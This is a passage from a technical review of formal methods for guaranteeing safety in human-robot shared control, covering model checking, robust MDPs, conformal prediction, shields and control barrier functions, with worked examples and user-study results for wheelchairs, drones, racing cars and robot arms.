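Experts may demonstrate no failures, because failures are dangerous or because they prefer to show what works. In Zhou and Li's 8 × 8 grid, the expert's own strategy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. They trained a learner on 10,000 of the expert's journeys, all of which avoided the unsafe cells. The learner learned that the goal was valuable but treated unsafe cells like other nearby cells, and its strategy entered an unsafe cell 82.6% of the time.

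Zhou and Li use counterexamples to supply the missing failures. When a strategy violates a limit on risk, a model checker can find a set of paths into unsafe states whose total probability exceeds the limit. For the random user in the five-state example, the single path s0, s1, s2 is enough, because its probability is 0.25 and the limit is 0.21.

The algorithm starts with any strategy known to be safe, such as staying still. It then repeats these steps:

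1. Learn rewards that fit the expert's demonstrations, and compute the best strategy for them.
2. Check that strategy against the specification.
3. If it is safe, add it to a list of candidates. If not, add the counterexample to a list of failures.
4. Learn new rewards that make the expert's behaviour look good and the failures look bad, giving the failures more weight for as long as the strategies remain unsafe.

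The algorithm stops when a safe strategy is close enough to the expert's, or when giving more weight to the failures no longer helps. Zhou and Li prove that it always ends with a safe strategy at least as close to the expert's as the one it started with. In the worst case, it returns the starting strategy, which keeps the robot still. In the grid, it did much better. The final strategy had a risk of 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and 4.2% with a limit of 5%.

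They also tested it on balancing a pole on a moving cart. A state was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was more than 0.3 units off-centre on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations kept the pole up for the full 200 steps without entering an unsafe state.

| Strategy | Calculated risk | Average steps before the pole fell |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 49.1% | 165 |
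| Safest possible | 0% | 8 |
| Corrected, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Corrected, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Corrected, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |

In a test with a pole on a cart, the safest strategy is to let the pole drop, because the cart then never moves far enough to reach an unsafe state. A designer who specified only safety would get this useless result. In another test, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley while obeying speed limits near the top. With a risk limit of 20%, the learned strategy never got the car out in time.

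The risks in the table come from an MDP that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, while the step counts come from running the strategies in the original simulator. The proof therefore covers the sampled model, and the risk in the simulator may differ.

In shared control, this kind of correction belongs in the assistance strategy. If it were applied to the learned human strategy instead, the model would represent a user who sometimes steers into danger as one who doesn't, and the machine would not help. Still, the grid example shows that learning a human strategy from successful journeys alone can be misleading. The learned strategy was more than three times as risky as the expert who supplied the demonstrations, so a calculation based on it would greatly overstate the expert's risk.

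Counterexamples can also help a machine that learns by trial and error. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent explore and build a simplified model of the states it visits. When the agent breaks the safety requirement too often, a model checker finds a small part of the model that explains the violations, and the agent practises on that part in simulation before exploring again. Violations fell by an average of 40.3% compared with standard learning algorithms, but the agent still has to run into some dangers to discover them.

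### What the tools can do now

Model checkers have become much easier to use since these studies. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as mature general-purpose tools. Both shared-control studies used PRISM. Robots in offices and care homes have run model checks repeatedly while working, updating their plans as their maps changed. Researchers have also checked models of people, including insulin-pump users, pharmacy staff and air traffic controllers. One recent project covers a system that manages the driver's attention in a shared-control car and accounts for errors in the neural networks that perceive the scene.

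The largest models have far more than 82,944 states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10 billion states. Models can be this large when they are very regular, because the checker can store them as compact diagrams instead of listing every transition. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this in Storm with a children's board game that has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. A diagram with 946 nodes stores all the transitions. Storm can also shrink the game by 95% by merging states that behave identically.

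These methods help most with checking. The bisection method still needs a separate unknown for every action in every state, and a learned human strategy may vary from cell to cell, leaving few identical states to merge. The 10-billion-state figure therefore doesn't mean that engineers can find the smallest change for a room full of moving people.

Storm can extract the best strategy and its probability of success, but for a realistic model the strategy is a table too long for anyone to read. Volk and colleagues show that a companion tool, PAYNT, can search for a strategy that fits into a small decision tree. For the board game, it took less than a minute to find a tree that amounts to picking whichever fruit is most plentiful. The search worked only after they told the tool which comparisons might matter. Such a short rule would make an assistance strategy much easier for an engineer to inspect.

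The checker, Storm, can also work when part of the state is hidden, as a wheelchair user's goal is. No algorithm can then find the best strategy in every case (the problem is undecidable), but Storm can compute upper and lower limits on how well the best strategy does. In a version of the game where someone secretly removes fruit before the start, the best possible chance of winning is 66.6% for a player who can see what is left and 66.0% for one who can't. The calculation took much longer than with everything visible.

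Even a computed probability depends on the checker's settings. Most checkers start with rough values and keep improving them until they change very little. Storm normally stops at a precision of one in a million and gives the chance of winning the ordinary game as 63.1%. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1, it stopped early and gave 58.2%. An engineer who needs to prove that a crash is a one-in-a-million event has to set a precision much tighter than 0.1.

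Methods for including people have advanced less than the tools. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) finds that researchers model the person as an opponent, a partner or a source of uncertain behaviour, or use the person's feedback without a model. It still lists human adaptation and variability among the opportunities for the field.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues give a recent example of the whole process. They start with a simulated driver, built on a psychological theory of how people perceive and decide, that follows another car along a single lane. They query it until they can summarise its behaviour in a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions. They then treat driving as a game and use the tool UPPAAL to find a strategy for the assistance that wins whatever the rest of the model does. The assistance normally leaves the driver's acceleration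 unchanged, but it gives the driver a hint if the gap to the car in front becomes too short and brakes if the danger becomes critical.

This kind of proof involves no probability of failure. Within the model, the car never overtakes the one in front before reaching its destination. But the 13-state summary only roughly approximates the simulated driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose to test each strategy against the full simulation and feed any failures back into the learning. They have not yet done this, and no human driver has taken part.

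## Does the proof hold when the person differs from the model?

Jansen and colleagues prove their guarantee "assuming that the user behaves according to the human strategy". Cubuktepe and colleagues also assume that the person intends every command to satisfy the specification and doesn't adapt to the help. The proof therefore doesn't cover a wheelchair user who turns back to talk to somebody instead of heading for the exit, or one who adapts by letting go of the joystick because the chair is steering well.

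### How many recordings are enough?

Both papers use Hoeffding's inequality to decide how much data to collect. It limits how far an average of independent results is likely to fall from the true average. If a person makes n independent journeys, each a success or a failure, then

P(|observed success rate − true success rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted chance of a larger error, gives

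n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(2/δ) is about 5.3. An error of at most 0.1 then takes 265 samples, and an error of at most 0.05 takes 1,060. These are the numbers in the two papers. (The 2016 paper prints the exponent without the square, but 265 fits only the squared version.)

The calculation works for whole journeys, provided that the person doesn't improve or tire between them. But both papers define a sample as a single command, and Cubuktepe and colleagues call their 1,060 samples "demonstrations". The commands within a journey can't count as separate samples of success, because they all lead to the same result. They also depend on one another, since each helps to determine where the person gives the next. Crossing an 8 × 8 grid from corner to corner takes at least 14 moves, so 265 commands make up fewer than 19 journeys, and even 19 would determine the success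 rate only to within 0.37.

Hoeffding's inequality also compares the true success rate with the rate in the recordings, but the model checker uses the learned strategy's rate. Inverse reinforcement learning matches the learned strategy to the recordings on features the engineer chose, such as the distance to the obstacle. Its success rate may still differ from the recorded one unless success is one of those features.

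Even an accurate success rate reveals little about particular states. The smallest wheelchair model has 2,304 states, so 265 commands leave at least 88% of them without any data. Engineers would need 265 commands in each state, or about 610,000 in total, to estimate how often a user goes left there with an error of at most 0.1 and 99% confidence per state. The learned strategy's predictions for states without data depend on the assumption that the person's costs are the same everywhere. Old recordings, however many there are, also cannot show how the person will steer after a month of practice.

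### A different user in the five-state example

The five-state example, with its risk limit of 0.21, shows what a wrong model costs. The machine's strategy there compensates for a user who picks the riskier actions, a and c, half the time. Now suppose that the real user always picks a and c, while the machine keeps the strategy it computed for the modelled user:

| Human weight b | Risk with the modelled user | Risk with a user who always picks a and c |
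|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.258 |
| 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.267 |

The help still lowers the risk, which would be 0.36 if this user acted alone. But the specification is not met in any row where the user has some control. The smallest-change method contributes to this because it changes the user's behaviour just enough to reach the limit, leaving no room for error. In the wheelchair study, the greedy repair happened to leave some room, since the combined strategy succeeded with probability 0.747 and only 0.7 was required.

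To protect against every possible user, the machine must never pick a or c itself, and b can be at most 0.29. With the learned strategy, b could be as high as 0.58, which doubles the control the user can have.

A more general bound shows how the human weight and the model's error work together. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the real person's action probabilities and the model's, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences in a state. At each step, the person affects the device with probability b, and a person who follows the model would have acted differently with probability at most d. Over T steps, the probability of any outcome therefore changes by at most

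1 − (1 − b·d)^T.

With b = 0.5, d = 0.02 and 14 steps, the risk increases by at most 0.13, so if the proved success rate is 0.75, the true rate could be as low as 0.62. This bound also covers a person who adapts, as long as they stay within d of the model at every step. But it is often far too pessimistic. For the user who always picks a and c at b = 0.5, the bound is 0.44, while the actual increase in risk is 0.048.

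Cubuktepe and colleagues examined what happens when the human strategy changes. In the drone study, they altered its probabilities by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 and computed new assistance each time. With a required success probability of 0.7, the smallest change that made the pair safe stayed between 0.032 and 0.037. The method can therefore help many kinds of operator with about equally small changes, provided it has the right model of each. The study doesn't test old assistance on a new operator. In the five-state example at b = 0.1, recomputing the assistance for the user who always picks a and c brings the risk back to 0.21, so a test that recomputes would miss the failure at 0.219.

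In the same experiment, when the operator's probabilities changed by at most 0.1, the machine's strategy had to change by up to 0.17. This gives some reason to worry about using old assistance after the operator's behavior changes.

### Proving it for a set of users

One remedy is to prove safety for a whole set of human strategies. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey the theory behind this. A robust MDP replaces exact transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, and an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks the worst. In shared control, nature can choose the person's strategy from a set U(s) in each state, which gives

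r(s) = max over σ_H in U(s) of Σ_α [b(s) · σ_H(s, α) + (1 − b(s)) · σ_M(s, α)] · Σ_s′ P(s, α, s′) · r(s′).

This is the ordinary risk equation with a maximum added. If r in the initial state is within the limit, the guarantee holds for every strategy in the set.

The simplest sets are intervals. In an interval MDP, each transition has a lowest and a highest possible probability. To find the worst case, the checker gives every outcome its lowest probability, then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes first. Suppose a move may lead to a crash (probability 0.05 to 0.15), to a narrow gap (0.2 to 0.5) with a later risk of 0.2, or to open floor (0.4 to 0.7) with no risk. The lowest values add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35. The checker adds 0.10 to the crash, raising it to its limit of 0.15, and 0.25 to the gap, raising it to 0.45. The worst risk is therefore 0.15 + 0.45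 × 0.2 = 0.24. The midpoints of the intervals would give 0.17.

Hoeffding's inequality can supply such intervals for a person's action probabilities, and it then becomes possible to calculate how much control a given amount of data justifies. Suppose the user in the five-state example picked the riskier action on exactly half of the recorded visits to each state. With 99% confidence in each interval, the results are:

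| Recorded visits to each state | Possible probability of the riskier action | Largest safe human weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 265 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1,060 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The first 50 visits raise the safe weight by more than the next 215 do. This suggests introducing assistance by giving the machine a large share in states where the person has rarely been, and reducing it as recordings accumulate. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2020) takes a related approach to a driver model. It sizes each state's uncertainty set by the number of samples from that state, so the sets shrink towards the true probabilities as the car collects data.

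The calculated risk also depends on which set of possible probabilities is used. In 2014 Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, recorded people in a driving simulator, sometimes while they answered calls or texts. They grouped the recordings into 150 clusters by road situation and posture, and used these to predict steering over the next 1.2 seconds. They then calculated each driver's chance of leaving a winding road. Treating the estimated probabilities as exact gave by far the lowest risk, which the researchers considered potentially too optimistic. Letting each probability vary within an interval gave very cautious results. Using a set of every distribution that explained the data nearly as well as the best one gave results in between.

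However, their intervals don't account for the number of observations. At a confidence level of 95%, an observed probability of 0.2 becomes 0.19 to 0.21, whether it comes from ten observations or ten thousand. The "confidence level" expresses how much the engineer trusts the data, not the probability that an interval contains the driver's true behaviour. A higher level gives narrower intervals.

With separate intervals for each state and a fixed, memoryless assistance strategy, the worst risk is the same whether the person keeps one strategy from the set or switches at every step. A user can therefore tire or learn without invalidating the proof, as long as they stay inside the intervals. But the calculation assumes that the user may be at their worst in every state at once. Real errors are often linked, since the same tremor affects every turn. Adding such links between states makes the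 result less pessimistic, but checking a strategy then becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large models.

If engineers have a short list of possible users, they can use a multi-environment MDP, which contains a complete model of each one. The user is fixed from the start. The best assistance may need memory, because the person's early commands help reveal which user is steering.

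The guarantee can also depend on what the person perceives. In a small example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if nature's choice cannot depend on the agent's latest action, but only 55 if it can. A driver who feels the steering wheel turn can similarly react to the controller's latest command. A proof that treats the two commands as independent may therefore be too optimistic for a car, though it may suit a wheelchair whose joystick gives no feedback.

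Checking a given assistance strategy against intervals is fast. Finding the smallest change to the user's behaviour is harder. The bisection method relies on a linear program, but the natural robust version of that program is not convex, so a standard solver may stop at a suboptimal answer.

Engineers also have to decide which parts of human behaviour the set covers. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) allows for errors in the predicted probabilities of a person's decisions. It assumes that the way the person carries out each decision is known, and leaves uncertainty about that to future work.

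### Separating the assumption about the person

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a proof into parts, each with its own assumptions. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, give an example with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

1. The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
2. If so, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
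3. If the channel does that, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

Together these prove that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. The proof doesn't require building the combined model, whose size grows exponentially with the number of parts.

In a wheelchair, the user could take the place of the sender, with an assumption such as "the user gives a wrong command at the door with probability below 0.1". Engineers could check this assumption on recordings of the user and check the chair's part of the proof separately. If the user's error rate later rose to 0.2, they would know which step of the proof had failed. The recordings would have to include driving with the chair's assistance on, because the assumption must hold for the user as part of the whole system.

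Mertens and colleagues also let probabilities be unknown parameters, so that a proof can cover every value in a range. This is hard in general, and even deciding whether any value satisfies a requirement is at least NP-hard. It becomes much easier if the risk only ever rises with the parameter. In the five-state example with b = 0.5 and the machine's original strategy, the risk is

(0.408 + 0.1h)²,

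where h is the user's probability of picking the riskier action. The risk always rises with h, so one check at the top of the range is enough. Mertens and colleagues prove a rule for establishing this property from the separate parts of a system. Their work is theoretical and includes no model of a person, so the wheelchair version remains a proposal.

### Bounds based on past prediction errors

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about how people choose. It measures how wrong a predictor has been and uses those errors to set a safety margin. Suppose a robot predicts a pedestrian's path. Engineers record N encounters, find the largest distance between the predicted and the real path in each, and sort these distances. For a permitted failure rate of α, the margin is the k-th smallest distance, where

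k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 encounters and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. If it is 60 cm, the next pedestrian will stay within 60 cm of the predicted path with probability at least 90%. The predictor can be poor, in which case the margin is simply large.

The guarantee requires the recordings and the new encounter to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. It also holds only on average over encounters, so it may fail much more often for one unusual person. It cannot establish very low risks from little data. A finite margin requires at least nine recordings for a failure rate of α = 0.1, and at least 999,999 for a rate of one in a million.

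People who react to the machine violate exchangeability. If a car uses the margin to drive differently, pedestrians walk differently, and the old errors no longer apply. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the car's plan gradually. They begin with a margin known to be safe, record new encounters, and add an allowance for how much people might react to the next plan. If r is the current margin and q the margin calculated from the new recordings, and q is no larger than r, the next margin is

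(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

κ limits how far people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. With r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.25, the next margin is 1.04 m rather than 0.8 m, because pedestrians may respond to the car's bolder driving. With high confidence, each new plan is safe at the chosen rate as soon as the car adopts it, provided the planner can find one that keeps the required margin. The proof that the margins settle down requires κ to be below 1/3.

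In the simulation used to test this, the pedestrian moved away from the car, and the predictor was deliberately designed to ignore that reaction. The margin was meant to contain 90% of the pedestrian's paths. The proposed method kept to that target while shrinking the margin to about 0.78. Calibrating only once gave a margin of about 0.54, which contained almost none of the paths. Recalibrating without an allowance for people's reactions also failed at first, then recovered as the margin settled.

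A path outside the margin isn't necessarily a collision, since the pedestrian may have stepped away from the car. In a second simulation, with six drones, none of the methods caused a collision. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so the allowance wasn't needed for safety there.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly, but they smooth the changes instead of adding an allowance. They prove that the process settles if a change in the margin causes a small enough change in behaviour, and their safety guarantee applies once it has settled. In a simulation with three vehicles that all reacted to one another, they aimed for the real position to fall outside the predicted region at most 10% of the time:

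| Calibration | Positions outside the region | Runs with a collision | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, retraining the predictor | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, calibrating once caused the opposite problem. Only 0.3% of positions fell outside the region when 15% would have been acceptable, and the excessive caution led to deadlocks. A designer therefore can't assume that an outdated margin will err toward caution. Repeating the calibration doesn't always make the margins settle either. With three vehicles, they began to change again in Binny and Dixit's longer run of the version without retraining.

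Both studies simulate pedestrians or vehicles around the device, not a person who shares its controls. A shared-control version could measure errors in predicting the user's commands, but κ would have to limit how strongly the user reacts to a change in the device's help. Someone who suddenly lets go of the joystick after a small improvement in that help would exceed any modest limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues have replaced a detailed model of the person with a few numbers that describe how strongly people react, which engineers still have to get right.

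### Updating the model during use

Engineers can also keep the model up to date and repeat the check while the device is working. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes this for a robot that helps someone put on a jacket. If the jacket snags, the robot can ask the person for help, try to free the jacket on its own, or stop. A Markov chain with ten main stages represents the task, and its unknown probabilities include the chance that the person's help fails.

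The robot revises each probability after every observation. After k observations, the estimate is

p = c₀/(c₀ + k) · p₀ + k/(c₀ + k) · (weighted average of the observations),

where p₀ is the initial estimate and c₀ sets how much it counts. If p₀ is 0.1, c₀ is 10, and the weighted failure rate over ten attempts is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.3. Older observations count for less, so the robot can follow a person who changes.

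Forgetting old observations faster lets the robot's estimate adjust sooner after a change but makes it noisier. Suppose the robot makes one observation a minute and each loses about 9% of its weight per minute. After a sudden change, the estimate takes about seven minutes to move halfway to the new value. It is only about as precise as an average of 21 observations, so if the true rate is 10%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points.

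Running a model checker after every observation could be too slow, so Rafiq and colleagues use one in advance to derive formulas for the risks, into which the robot inserts the latest probabilities. This could also work in the five-state example. If the estimate of h rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while b is 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 0.229. The machine would have to stop picking a and c and lower b to about 0.41 to bring the risk back to 0.21.

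The repeated check applies to the estimated person, so it can pass before the estimate matches the real one. It also depends on correct formulas. Rafiq and colleagues' printed simplified formula for the risk of an undetected snag gives −0.35 when the chance of detecting a possible snag is 0.9 and the chance of continuing to monitor it is 0.2. A probability can't be negative, so an engineer would have to derive the formula again before using it. The researchers tested the robot's basic reactions in physical dressing trials with simulated snags, but evaluated the updating and checking only by calculation. Their model covers only snags and omits much of the robot's physical movement.

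*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) applies updating to shared control. The system estimates how rationally the person is behaving during use. It prepares a bank of strategies in advance so that it doesn't have to solve a new planning problem at each update. The evaluation used 30-second interactions with simulated people at different levels of rationality. The researchers built these simulated people from the same bank of strategies, so the test shows whether the system can recognise a kind of person it already models, but not how well it handles a real user, who may not resemble any of them.

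## Can safety be guaranteed without a model of the person?

Cubuktepe and colleagues base their guarantee on a learned human strategy, so the guarantee can fail if the user behaves differently. A safety filter instead checks each command before the device carries it out. It passes the command on unchanged if the device would still have a way to stay safe afterward, and otherwise substitutes another. Because the filter can replace any unsafe command, engineers can prove that the device stays safe without predicting what the person will ask for, though they still need a model of the device and its surroundings.

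The filter has to look ahead because an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the basic problem of safety-critical control. For example, a wheelchair that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 m/s² needs half a metre to stop. If it is heading toward a staircase 20 cm away, no command can keep it from going over the edge, even though it is still on the floor.

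### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed a filter called a shield for devices with discrete states and actions. They designed it to prevent accidents while a machine learns by trial and error, but their safety proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its actions, so a person can take the learner's place.

The engineer treats the task as a game between the device and its surroundings, in which the surroundings may do anything the engineer's model permits. The winning region W contains every state from which the device can stay safe forever, whatever the surroundings do. To find it, an algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the device inside the set. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. In state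 s, the shield then allows

allowed(s) = {α : every possible next state after α is in W}.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Opening the valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and once open it must stay open for at least three seconds. People may draw off anywhere from 0 to 1 litre per second. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because at 94 the three seconds could bring the level to 100. It blocks the valve even if somebody nearly always draws water, because the calculation uses no probabilities.

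Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if the action would be dangerous in some world that fits the engineer's model. However, the basic version replaces a blocked action with an arbitrary safe one, which may be nothing like what the person wanted. They suggest having the learner rank several actions so that the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one. Wheelchair users can't supply a ranking with every sip, but a designer could rank the alternatives by how similar they are to the user's command.

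*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) applies shields to a human operator who directs a drone through planning software. One rule requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two time steps. If the operator orders it to stay over a location in the zone, the shield allows the visit and then sends the drone to a waypoint outside. But the planning software still assumes the drone is in the zone, so its next instruction may be impossible to carry out from the drone's real position. The shield then has to correct that instruction too, and the corrections can continue indefinitely.

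No shield for this mission can always guarantee that it will return control within a fixed number of steps. Humphrey and colleagues therefore designed one that guarantees this where possible. Elsewhere, it chooses the correction that could end soonest if the operator cooperates, such as ordering the drone to wait somewhere until its real position catches up. The shield can keep the drone safe without assuming anything about the operator, but it needs such an assumption to return control quickly.

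### Filters for continuous movement

Wheelchairs and cars move continuously, so engineers replace the winning region with a safety value function, V. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the stairs, with negative values for failure. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows command u. Then

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }.

V is the smallest margin the device would ever have if it did its best to stay safe from now on. The device can stay safe forever from any state in which V is at least 0. Calculating V in this way is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. For the wheelchair, the smallest margin is the distance to the stairs minus the stopping distance:

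V = d − v²/2,

with d in metres and the speed v in metres per second.

The simplest filter leaves every command alone while V is positive, then takes over completely with the safest action. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. This is a function h that is at least 0 only in safe states, and for which some command always satisfies

h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α · h(current state),

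where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. The permitted drop shrinks as h approaches 0, so h can't become negative. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the person's.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, prove that V can serve as h. Let Q(x, u) be the smallest margin the device would have if it carried out u now and did its best afterwards. With γ = 1 − α, the condition becomes

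Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x).

Suppose the chair is 1.5 m from the stairs, its user commands a steady 1 m/s, and the filter runs once every half-second. V is 1 m. Another half-second at the same speed would lower V to 0.5 m, but with γ = 0.7 the smooth filter allows no less than 0.7 m, so it slows the chair slightly.

| Time | Distance, last-moment filter | Braking (m/s²) | Distance, smooth filter | Braking (m/s²) |
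|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.50 m | 0 | 1.50 m | 0.34 |
| 0.5 s | 1.00 m | 0 | 1.04 m | 0.42 |
| 1.0 s | 0.50 m | 1.00 | 0.68 m | 0.43 |
| 1.5 s | 0.13 m | 1.00 | 0.43 m | 0.35 |
| 2.0 s | 0 m, stopped | – | 0.27 m | 0.20 |

The smooth filter acts earlier but never brakes even half as hard. Its columns would be the same if the user tried to speed up, because the closest permitted command would not change.

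A last-moment filter that checks only the current value of V can act too late. If the chair started 1.3 m away, V would be 0.8 m, then 0.3 m, then −0.2 m, so the filter would act only after the chair had passed the point where it could stop in time. Engineers can prevent this by checking the predicted next state or by making decisions more often.

Another kind of filter accepts a command only if a backup plan, such as braking the chair to a halt, would still work afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such methods and compares the sets of states in which each filter stays inactive.

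### Smooth and last-moment filters in a race

Calculating V exactly is practical only for devices that can be described by a few numbers, about six at most according to Oh and colleagues. A racing car needs many more, so they trained a neural network to estimate Q by trial and error in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks. The network's inputs include the car's speed, tyre slip and distance from the edge of the track, but no estimate of the driver's intentions. To give the network enough experience of danger, the researchers began many training runs in bad situations, such as approaching a corner at full throttle.

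They then recruited 83 people at their university and divided them into three groups with similar experience. The average participant had driven a car but had little or no experience of racing. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their group's condition, and five more minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the smooth filter, 29 had the last-moment filter and 25 had none. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance in that session, so that expecting help would not favour one group. Arrows on the screen showed when a filter changed the steering, throttle or brake.

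The smooth filter intervened for 30.3% of the time and the last-moment filter for 19.7%. But the average change to the driver's command was smaller with the smooth filter, at 0.184 compared with 0.305. (The change is the distance between the driver's command and the final one, with each control on a scale from −1 to 1.)

A failure meant leaving the track or hitting the other car. The smooth filter reduced failures almost to zero, a significant improvement over no filter. It also had fewer failures than the last-moment filter, but that difference was not significant. The clear benefit was keeping the car on the track, as collisions did not differ significantly between the groups.

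Participants felt significantly more in control with the smooth filter than with the last-moment one. Those without a filter rated their control highest on average, but not significantly higher than the smooth group did. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter doesn't reduce the sense of control, but with groups of 29 and 25, the study could easily have missed a modest loss. Satisfaction was significantly higher with the smooth filter than in either of the other groups. Both filters used the same network to judge danger, so the study is good evidence that drivers prefer frequent small corrections to rarer large ones.

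Participants also rated driving with the last-moment filter as less predictable than driving without it. That result is unreliable because their answers to the two predictability questions hardly agreed. The consistency score was 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

The researchers included the final session to check for over-reliance on the filters. Average lap times got worse in both groups that had just lost a filter, while the group that never had one continued to improve. The two filter groups ended up slightly slower than the unassisted group. None of these differences was significant, so they are at most weak evidence that the filters slowed learning. Ten minutes of assistance is also too short to show what happens when somebody drives with a filter every day.

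The proof that the car stays safe applies to the exact V, but the network only approximates V. In practice, when the filter searched all possible commands for the one closest to the driver's that the network rated as safe, it did not prevent enough failures. Oh and colleagues had to restrict the search to 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the safest action. The final filter gives the driver's command the largest share that the network rates as safe.

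Designers also have to choose γ. Tests with a computer driver showed that a higher γ makes the ride smoother but changes the driver's commands more. The researchers picked 0.7 after trying the filter themselves, and the later tests suggested that this was a good compromise.

### Filtering after the commands are blended

A filter can also catch the unsafe averages that blending produces, if it checks the blend and not just the two original commands. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm with seven joints. The system first averages the person's and the machine's target positions for the robot's hand. BarrierIK then looks for joint angles that bring the hand close to that average while keeping every part of the arm away from obstacles.

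Let θ be the joint angles and h(θ) the distance to an obstacle minus a chosen safety margin. Each small movement Δθ has to satisfy

∇h(θ) · Δθ + k₁h + k₂h³ ≥ 0.

The first term estimates how much the movement will change the clearance, and the constants k₁ and k₂ determine how quickly the arm may approach an obstacle. If k₁ is 0.5, k₂ is negligible and the arm has 4 cm to spare, the next movement may use up at most 2 cm.

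In simulation, Guler and colleagues compared BarrierIK with a method that only adds a penalty for coming close to obstacles. Such a method can accept a collision if following the target closely is worth more than the penalty. In one task the hand had to pass through the openings of a shelf-like frame, along a target path that deliberately clipped the edges. In the other, three obstacles moved slowly around it. The average number of collisions over 40 trials was:

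| Obstacle avoidance | Shelf | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.13 | 13.43 |
| Penalty | 19.30 | 1.55 |
| BarrierIK | 16.80 | 2.05 |

BarrierIK had slightly more collisions with moving obstacles than the penalty method, but its collisions were shorter and shallower in both tasks. Its movements were jerkier.

A true barrier function would have prevented all collisions from a safe start. BarrierIK checks the arm's position only at intervals and assumes the clearance changes linearly between them, so the arm can briefly enter an obstacle. It also doesn't account for an obstacle's speed.

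Ten people then used a simulated version of the arm in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket. They tried each of the three obstacle avoidance settings with and without assistance towards the cubes, in random order. The success rate was around 80% in most conditions. When the arm had no obstacle avoidance or only the penalty, adding assistance led to more collisions. BarrierIK had the fewest collisions of the three assisted conditions, but BarrierIK without assistance had the fewest overall. In this cluttered scene, the safety benefit seems to have come from the filter and not from the assistance.

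Guler and colleagues report that people felt safer and trusted the system more with both assistance and BarrierIK, but none of the differences in ratings between conditions was significant. Some participants preferred that combination, while others preferred to steer with neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance.

The evidence from a walking robot is similarly tentative. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), the robot stayed at least 0.25 m from the centre of an obstacle with shared control, compared with 0.16 m when people steered alone. Operators had to intervene less, but the user study found no statistically significant improvement in safety.

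### People whose actions the filter can't change

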